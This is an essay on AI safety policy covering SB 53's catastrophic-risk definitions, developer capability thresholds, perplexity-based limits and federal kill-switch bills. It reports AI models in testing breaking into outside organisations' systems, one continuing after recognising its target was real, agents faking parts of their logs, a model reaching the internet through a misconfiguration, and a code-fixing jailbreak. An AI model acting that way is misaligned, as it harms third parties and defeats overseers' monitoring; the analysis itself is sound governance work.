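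The word "material" leaves unclear how likely the harm has to be. A broad reader would call a 1-in-1,000 chance of a million deaths material, because it amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, twenty times the act's figure. A narrow reader might dismiss it as remote because its probability is only 0.1 per cent. The deception category has the same problem, because it depends on whether an incident shows "materially increased" risk. An increase in the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 doubles the risk but adds only a hundredth of a percentage point.

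The word "imminent" matters most for biological weapons. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the developer plans to publish the model's weights next week. An attack might still be a year away. If "imminent" means within hours or days, the government would have to wait. On a broader reading, the risk is already imminent because nobody can recall the weights once they are public. SB 53 also uses the word, but only to shorten the deadline for a report to 24 hours. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the reporting section, an imminent risk of death or serious injury to one person is enough to trigger that deadline.

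The term "single incident" does not specify how to count incidents. If a model breaks into 40 companies in a month and does $30 million of damage to each, the total is $1.2 billion. This crosses the threshold if one model pursuing one task counts as one incident, but not if each victim counts as a separate incident, because each would reach only 3 per cent of the threshold. AI agents can easily cause harm spread across many victims, since many copies can run at once.

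"Materially contribute" can be read broadly, to cover a model that made the harm noticeably easier, quicker or larger, or narrowly, to cover only a model without which the harm would not have happened. The exclusion for public information supports the narrow reading. A developer could argue that everything its model told a terrorist was already in some journal, even though finding, combining and correcting the material may have been the hard part.

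Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it meets four conditions at once: foreseeability, materiality, a single incident and material contribution. If a developer's lawyers thought each condition was 80 per cent likely to be met and treated them as independent, they would calculate the chance of meeting all four as 0.8^4, or about 41 per cent. They could then conclude in good faith that the risk was probably not catastrophic. This calculation exaggerates the effect because the conditions overlap, but having many conditions still gives a cautious company many grounds for deciding that the definition is not met.

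### Anthropic's three incidents

A case from July 2026 shows what these definitions cover. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that in six of those runs a model gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. Anthropic groups the six runs into three incidents affecting three organisations. The earliest dated to April.

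The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Anthropic's instructions told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. In the most serious incident, a model obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model's code ran on 15 outside systems. The post mentions no injuries and gives no estimate of the financial damage. It says no model deliberately tried to escape or copied itself elsewhere.

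Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic. The Associated Press report *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) relies mainly on the company's post. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that such accounts are largely self-reported and may change. Anthropic said it was talking to METR about an independent review.

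This analysis assumes that all three models count as frontier models under SB 53. The first category does not apply because nobody tampered with Anthropic's own weights. One could argue that Anthropic lost control of the models, since they attacked systems it never meant them to access, but this matters only if someone was hurt.

The second category is a closer fit, because the act lists cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew at the time what was happening. But the harm is far too small. Even if each organisation had spent $5 million on repairs, the total would be 1.5 per cent of the $1 billion threshold.

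The incidents don't seem to fit the deception category either. Mythos 5 suspected early on that it was on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. Opus 4.7's behaviour is more worrying because it recognised that its target was real and carried on, but Anthropic could read its reasoning. Neither model was trying to deceive the developer. On the published facts, the incidents meet none of the four categories. This makes them a clearer example of the gap than the Hugging Face breach, where the agents faked parts of their logs.

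The draft AEGIS Act's test for halting a model would probably give the same result. A cyberattack is one of its listed causes, but the damage was small, and Anthropic had stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23. One can argue that the danger lay in what the models might do next, such as attacking a hospital instead of a small company. To halt them on that ground, the government would have to show that such an attack was imminent.

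The draft's duty to report a model that "breaks containment" is harder to apply. Anthropic's post says that OpenAI's models exploited a flaw to get out, while Claude, in Anthropic's own incidents, used an open path. On a narrow reading, a model that leaves by an open path has not broken containment, because there was none. If the bill's wording matches Cimino's summary, it might therefore cover OpenAI's breach but miss all three of Anthropic's incidents. On a broader reading, reaching systems outside the intended test would be enough, and all three would qualify.

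Anthropic found the incidents on July 24, notified the organisations on July 27 and told the public on July 30, well within the 15 days that SB 53 allows. A defender of the high threshold could argue that the company did the right thing without a legal duty. But the earliest breach was about three months old by then, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed nothing. Lowenstein Sandler point out that both companies held the main evidence of the incidents they caused and examined it only after an outside event.

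The case also weakens the argument about false alarms, at least for reporting. A duty to report every confirmed intrusion into a real third party's systems would have produced three reports from more than 141,000 test runs, few enough for an agency to review quickly.

California also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. A breach during testing might appear in one of these summaries, but that again depends on whether the company thinks the breach bears on catastrophic risk.

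Other rules depend less on harm. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face events to the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. In Congress, three of the FRONTIER Act's four triggers for a critical safety incident require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong.

### The dispute over the draft

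Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that the draft set "an absurdly high bar" for restricting a model. Encode co-sponsored SB 53, which contains the same figures, so his objection goes beyond the numbers. He objects that the government would have to prove several things in court, starting with an imminent catastrophe. He also thinks the draft would stop states from enforcing their own orders to suspend a model. He believes it would leave the public less protected from catastrophe than it is now.

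Cimino replied that Anthropic had taken the threshold "directly from existing standards in California law". He added that the threshold would not absolve companies of liability or limit the government's other tools, and that such a substantial power needed protection against abuse.

He is right about where the figures come from, but no order to stop a model depends on them under SB 53. A threshold that is tolerable for a short report may be too high for an emergency power, particularly once the drafters add the word "imminent". Arnold and Llerena's case for narrow triggers on onerous duties supports making a halt harder to obtain than a report, but it does not show that 50 casualties is the right threshold.

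Cimino says that national security authorities and export controls would survive, but CNA reports that the draft explicitly prohibits any other federal department, agency or officer from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. Both statements could be true if those powers restrict who may receive a model without formally suspending it. Anthropic still faces a problem whether or not the powers that the federal government used against it in June survive. If they do, a high threshold in a new law gives the company little protection from abuse. If they do not, the draft removes more federal power than Cimino suggests.

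Mowshowitz draws the opposite lesson from the June suspension. He thinks the government can already stop a model, but only in a damaging and improvised way, and that a formal power open to quick challenge in court would be better. But he goes too far when he says that an incident like the Hugging Face one would not trigger anything without $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths. SB 53 can require a report after a single injury, and its deception category does not require any injury. The draft's power to halt a model depends on the risk of a catastrophe, so the government could act before one happens.

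Anthropic told lawmakers that the draft bill's wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, Stanciuc reports. The company was less definite about the harm threshold, with Cimino saying only that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" and that Anthropic welcomed further discussion. He also said the company was considering stricter incident reporting. On November 5, Baker Botts still described the bill as an early, private draft and gave the same figures. No revised text appears to have become public since.

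The choice of figures would matter more in a federal law than in California's. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California passes hundreds of bills a year and can correct a definition fairly quickly, while Congress may take years even when most members agree. The group therefore wants any federal law to let an agency change which incidents developers must report. According to Bullock, the FRONTIER Act gives the government strong powers to write such rules, while Anthropic's draft gives it almost none.

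## Triggers that developers set for themselves

Since 2023, the leading AI companies have published policies that name dangerous capabilities and promise safeguards, or a halt, if a model acquires them. A developer can rewrite its own policy at any time, while Congress might take years to fix a badly worded definition. The Trump administration would mostly leave the matter to these policies, and there are decent reasons for doing so.

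Developers know their models better than any agency does, and they can test for a capability directly where lawmakers have to use a proxy such as training compute. They can also replace a test quickly, whereas California reviews its definitions only once a year. In August 2026 OpenAI was assessing how well a new model, GPT-6 Astra, could hack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently.

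Good practice can also spread without a law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy each other's safety measures to attract staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own recollection. He also proposes legislation in the same essay, so he doesn't think the example is enough.

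On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police", under which the companies accept internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. None of the three commitments is a trigger, because a company could meet them all without naming a capability at which it would stop.

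### From test to safeguard

A capability threshold describes something a model can do and attaches a safeguard to it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two levels. "High" means that a model makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and "Critical" means that it opens a new one. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of two things without much human help:

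- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems;
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI first runs automated tests and decides in advance what score on each one would suggest that the model may have reached the threshold. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses and gives it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would try to obtain both. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask experts to investigate further. The group considers the scores but doesn't have to follow them, and the framework calls for "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

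A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. The advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI therefore sets the thresholds, runs the tests, interprets the results and decides how to respond.

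Whether the safeguards are good enough is the hardest step for outsiders to check. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters should catch some of the remaining 8.5 per cent, but the framework sets no minimum for the combined result. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum commentary, criticised the safeguards against misuse on this point, calling it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". It also said the Critical threshold for cybersecurity sounded extremely high. Astra met that threshold less than 17 months after OpenAI published the text.

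Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy both tie safeguards to a model's capabilities. DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and uses early-warning tests to show when a model is getting close to one. But the companies set their thresholds in different places. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that these differences make it hard for outsiders to verify that a model has crossed a threshold or to compare what each company then requires. It warns that without common minimum thresholds, companies could compete by lowering their standards.

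### What the developer may change

OpenAI can change almost any part of its framework. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A capability that threatened 900 lives could therefore fall outside the framework, although the figure in SB 53 is 50. OpenAI says its other safety measures cover many smaller harms.

OpenAI used this definition to remove a risk category in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that it would address the problem through rules on how people use its products. That may be a sensible division of labour, but OpenAI did not need approval from anyone outside the company to make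 the change.

The framework also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These are real constraints, although OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

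In early versions of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, in effect since February 24, 2026, replaced that promise with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but the company itself would judge whether that condition was met.

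A serious argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops and the others carry on, the world may gain little safety and lose the careful developer's influence. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, had the same worry in 2023. In Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?*, he instead proposed that all frontier developers should pause when one developer's model failed a dangerous-capability test. A shared auditor could write this duty into its contracts with them. He was "not particularly excited" about a purely voluntary version and expected that governments would eventually have to enforce the pause.

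The people who apply a threshold can change too. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team remains. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, states that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The 2025 framework gives that group a definite role in every threshold decision. The newer post covers a wider range of decisions, which might explain the looser wording.

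### When developers did stop

Commercial pressure does not always keep developers from pausing, since OpenAI stopped work several times in the summer and autumn of 2026, at some disadvantage to itself. It is more useful to ask whether OpenAI stopped because of its written thresholds.

| What stopped | What prompted it | Written trigger or discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Internal Astra work without stricter security, from August 7 | OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Written trigger, though management chose the response |
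| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks | The Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra | Mostly discretion |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, until August 28 | The same two causes | Mostly discretion |
| Training and evaluation of the most capable models, for 11 days after a September 20 incident | A model in training reached the internet | Discretion, perhaps after an internal alarm rule |
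| The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | Apparently discretion |

The threshold in the first row came closest to working as intended. OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the day after it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. It paused the Astra work that did not yet meet its tighter controls and extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

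Yet for a Critical model, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI continued the Astra work that met the new controls. It can defend this in two ways. First, "cannot rule out" is not a finding that the model is Critical, so the requirement may not have applied yet. Second, the halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards, which in principle it can do by writing a document. A separate clause requires those safeguards to be good enough.

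OpenAI formally designated Astra as Critical on September 1, four days after it restarted the large training run. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on September 3. This was the first time a model had crossed the framework's highest threshold, and the September 1 designation stopped nothing on the day OpenAI made it. But the company had already delayed parts of the work for weeks, and it limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. The prospect of crossing the threshold may have done more good than the crossing itself, though OpenAI controlled when the finding became official.

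OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the Hugging Face breach and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for the two-week training pause. The 2025 framework contains no rule that a break-in must stop training, and OpenAI said it needed an approach that "extends beyond" that framework. Management acted on a danger that the written thresholds did not cover. This is some reason to trust developers, because a company that followed only its written framework might have kept training.

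OpenAI then wrote a new trigger, which looks better designed than the old ones because it depends on an event, sets a short deadline and defaults to stopping when the evidence is unclear. Under the monitoring system OpenAI described on August 18, a likely breach of a critical security boundary sends an urgent alert to three teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are "expected" to pause the activity, which is weak wording.

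On September 20, a model in training used a misconfiguration in the system that looks up internet addresses to get online. Monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Management then halted training and evaluation of all OpenAI's most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The August rule could explain why staff stopped the suspicious run, but not why management ordered the wider halt.

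OpenAI's management probably also used its discretion when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI later said only that it holds back models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. The decision could rest on the framework's general requirement for adequate safeguards before release, but OpenAI has not pointed to a number or a test that forced it.

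These pauses show that a developer can act quickly without a legal order, but they give much less assurance that it will do so again. According to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI complains that it accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the pre-training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to safety incidents. If pauses depend on whether executives think the company can tolerate a delay, they will be least likely when competition is closest.

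OpenAI seems to accept part of this criticism. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Training would stop until someone had made the case for continuing, whereas under a capability threshold it goes on until someone finds a danger. OpenAI was still writing the framework to put this into practice.

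### A shared limit based on perplexity

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, on November 22, 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a trigger that all frontier developers could share, in the form of limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

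Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. The model reads a passage one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. The test looks at the probability it gave to the token that really came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N tokens

Here p is the probability of the correct token, and perplexity is e raised to the power of this average. If a model gave two successive correct tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, its log-perplexity would be about 1.04 and its perplexity about 2.8. Lower values are better, and a perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of zero.

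OpenAI's figures fall from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.76 for a model that began producing what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these use natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from 37 per cent to 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" between 0.70 and 0.68, a probability of roughly 50 per cent, but admits he doesn't know what they will be.

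Unlike training compute, the measure should register improvements that come from better algorithms. For this reason, a METR employee writing in a personal capacity called it "directionally much better than just compute" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A developer could also calculate it during training, before anyone had designed a test for the model's new abilities.

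The greatest weakness of a perplexity limit is that it measures only pre-training. Reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity, as Pachocki acknowledges. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, though they were released almost three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's score might therefore have allowed nearly all of that progress. A developer could avoid the limit by stopping pre-training slightly short of it and using the remaining computing power for reinforcement learning.

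A developer could also change its score by changing how it divides text into tokens, because the score is an average per token and companies divide text differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 210. If one divides the passage into 300 tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.70. If the other uses 250 longer tokens, its log-perplexity is 0.84, so it looks much further from the danger zone. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests reporting bits per byte, which removes this distortion by dividing the loss by the length of the text. Microsoft has published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which is directly comparable only because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokens and had permission to use OpenAI's test data.

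OpenAI's published numbers come from tests on its internal codebase, so outsiders cannot verify them. A company could also score badly on such a test by training on less code, without making its model any less capable in biology. A limit would give developers a reason to make their scores look worse, whereas they usually want them to look good. Investors might partly offset this incentive because they want to see progress.

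Perplexity scores could misjudge danger even if developers report them honestly. Like training compute, they can miss a dangerous specialised system, and two models with equal scores can have very different safeguards. Google DeepMind researchers also caution that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Text also contains some randomness that no model can predict, which sets a floor on the score, but nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects that as models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger jumps in ability, so evenly spaced limits would allow ever larger jumps between them. Perplexity is probably more useful for anticipating when surprises will occur than for judging how dangerous they will be.

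The proposal isn't yet a usable trigger. Pachocki gives one possible milestone, a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) relays Reuters' observation that he does not specify how to measure it or who would verify it. He also set no first limit and no date. About a week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that the criteria for passing the first limit focus on how well people can monitor the models. They left open how to enforce the limits and what part governments might play. Altman hopes companies can adopt the idea under the White House Accord, but it would still be voluntary.

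### How SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable

California's SB 53 requires each large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must include the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses the content. A developer that breaks its own rules risks the same penalty as one that fails to report an incident. It may change the framework, but it must publish any material change within 30 days and give a justification.

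The first public dispute over this duty came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release lacked safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required against a misaligned model, meaning one that does harm on its own initiative. If so, OpenAI had broken SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous, but read it as requiring those safeguards only when a High model could also act on its own over long periods. Its indirect tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do so.

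The disagreement is about how to read a table. For a model with High cyber capability, the column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines" requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and sets no other condition. The phrase OpenAI relies on, "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", is in the neighbouring column, which describes the risk. The Midas Project's reading fits the text better. The rule's purpose gives OpenAI's reading some support, because a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to evade its controls. OpenAI could also dispute whether its internal use was large-scale.

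If a company drafts its own duty, unclear wording should arguably count against the company, as ambiguity in an insurance policy often counts against the insurer. SB 53 has no such rule. The law could even encourage vaguer promises, since a flat commitment to halt is easier to break than a commitment to use holistic judgment.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The company says its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. If California can enforce only the newer document, promises made solely in the Preparedness Framework are voluntary again.

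## Government power to stop a model

In 2026, OpenAI decided for itself when to stop training and when to start again. Several federal proposals would let the government make that decision, at least in an emergency. They differ on which officials would have the power, what those officials must show, and whether a court would approve an order first or review it afterwards.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | What would justify it | Procedure |
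|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | An incident that has already happened | Order takes effect at once; company can appeal |
| FRONTIER Act | Department of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | Written finding, or a provisional order on a preliminary one |
| Anthropic's draft (AEGIS Act) | A federal judge in Washington | A foreseeable and imminent catastrophe | Commerce must apply to the court |
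| Senate talks | Undecided | A model the government considers unsafe | Company could go to federal court |
| Amodei's outline | A regulator | Tests that show too much danger | Government or licensed testers examine the model |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, by passing the law | Superintelligence; for the temporary pause, nothing further | A permanent ban, and a pause until federal rules exist |

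### An order from Homeland Security

The fullest procedure is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), the bill from Lieu and Moran. The copy on Lieu's website dates from July 13, ten days before they introduced it. The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill lists four kinds:

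- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut a system down, or interference with one;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage;
- a system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

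Only the second kind requires harm. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", which doesn't quite match the bill's text. Under the bill, much less than a catastrophe is enough, but something must already have gone wrong. If a test showed that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, the department could not act until the model misbehaved or the harm began.

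The last category is very broad. It would cover a shopping agent that pursues the unintended goal of collecting loyalty points instead of finding the lowest price. The bill deals with this by requiring that any response be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The department could slow a system down or suspend some accounts instead of shutting the system off. It could also redefine each year which companies and systems the law covers, but it could not change the list of incidents.

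A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The department would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no end date for an order and no test for lifting one, so a shutdown would last until the department or the court ended it.

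The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), criticises a proposed framework with the opposite default to Lieu's bill. The framework requires the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office, to evaluate each model before release. CAISI cannot block a model, and the developer may release it if CAISI misses its deadline. The institute concludes that this check "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". An understaffed office would let dangerous models through under this framework, while under Lieu's bill it could leave a harmless model switched off.

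Lieu's bill also has a loophole that seems to be accidental. A "technical defect" that causes a violation does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This makes sense for a late form but much less for a broken shutdown mechanism, and the clause has no exception for emergency orders. If a company received an order and its shutdown mechanism failed, it could argue that the failure was a technical defect and that it had 30 days to repair it.

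### Commerce and the courts

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model even if no incident had occurred. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), published in July by Lori Trahan's office, the secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary could also issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, before the government had finished investigating.

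The word "imminent" may limit the government's power less than it seems to. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to be present or impending, but not the harm, so a model that can help a novice make a pathogen would qualify at once. A court might object that this reading leaves "imminent" with almost no meaning, but Commerce would have a respectable textual argument for it.

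According to Business Today, which relayed Politico's report, Anthropic's draft would require the Commerce Department to ask a judge of the District Court for the District of Columbia to suspend a model, even if the department had found an imminent risk. Other agencies could not suspend it.

A judge is a check on an official who acts out of personal hostility. But the evidence would come largely from the developer and from evaluators the developer is allowed to pay, as long as the payment doesn't depend on their results. The process would also take time, because an evaluator could wait up to 72 hours before telling Commerce about the danger, and Commerce would then have to prepare a case. The court stage could still be quick if the bill lets federal judges grant temporary restraining orders, which they can do within a day.

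*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators might introduce a bill the following week, but no text appears to have become public since. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were discussing a "duty of care". Under the proposal, the Commerce Department could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send in its own auditors. Reuters could not establish what "reasonable" would mean. The negotiators were also considering a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a release, but had not settled how much power the government would have.

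A duty of care would put more of the burden on developers, who would have to show that they had been careful before anyone proved their models dangerous. But President Trump said on September 14 that existing authorities were adequate, which Reuters took as a hint that he would not sign new rules. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

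Amodei's outline of November 30 goes further than his company's draft. He wants developers to assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before release. The extent of the government's power to block models is less clear. Common Dreams describes authority to block models that officials consider unsafe, while UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) mentions only a ban on release. A ban on release alone would still let a company use an unreleased model to build the next one. Amodei also proposes safety thresholds that a company must meet before it advances its models further, and these would restrict training under either account.

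Charlie Bullock called the essay "very good" but said that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". He pointed out that its lobbyists had supported only one federal bill, the October draft. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object to approving models one at a time. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so companies could use official approval to justify carrying on.

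### How much discretion should officials have?

Supporters of a broad power worry about dangers that nobody has listed. Ted Lieu said it was "imperative" for the federal government to have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", in his office's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*. Moran framed the issue as stewardship, which to him means "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build".

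One of the better arguments against limiting officials to a fixed list of risks draws on Amodei's June policy essay for Anthropic. He explains that the company favoured transparency over detailed rules in earlier years because it is hard to anticipate what a technology will do until it is too late to manage easily. A law written too early risked "missing the most crucial sources of actual risk". He thinks the main risks are now clear enough to name. But if lawmakers were likely to miss them in 2024, they could well miss the next ones, and an official who can act only on a fixed list would be unable to respond.

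In the same essay, Amodei compares AI models to aircraft and wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release on safety grounds. He would limit this power to four kinds of risk and add protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Fist, Khan and colleagues share this concern in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, which calls for some preparation for automated AI research but opposes new regulatory apparatus "that is likely to be misused", for instance by concentrating power in a few companies.

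Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026), an opinion column, opposes government control over the pace of development more generally. It notes that OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 over fears that now look exaggerated, and warns against treating each stronger model as "an automatic excuse for giving governments more control". GPT-2 is a fair example of a false alarm, but it is little guide to models that have since broken into real companies. The column also argues that large firms can afford compliance costs more easily than new competitors can. This is a good objection to expensive audits, but a less persuasive one to stop orders, which would mainly affect the large firms.

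### The order of June 12

The government has already forced a company to withdraw AI models without using any of these bills. Late on Friday, June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Goldstein 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). Anthropic shut off access for everyone, presumably because it could not sort its users by nationality overnight.

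By May, the White House had already vetoed wider access to an earlier Mythos model, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #167*. That veto limited who could start using the model, whereas the June order took models away from people who were already using them.

The legal basis was export control law, which restricts sending sensitive goods and technology abroad. Neither Goldstein nor Mowshowitz names a statute. US export rules generally treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, which would explain why the order depended on nationality.

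Goldstein describes the stated reason only as "undefined national security concerns". Mowshowitz writes in *AI #173* that the administration said it had learned from Amazon that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. He adds that officials called Amodei, who explained why he saw no need to shut the model down, and that they felt he was not taking them seriously enough.

According to Mowshowitz, the jailbreak was a request for Fable to fix some code, which an attacker could then use to work backwards from the fix to the flaw. In the demonstration, Fable found weaknesses that Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find easily. Mowshowitz is a critic of the order, and officials may have had evidence they did not publish. But if he is right, the order's legal basis poorly matches the reason for it, because an American user could do the same damage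 with the same request.

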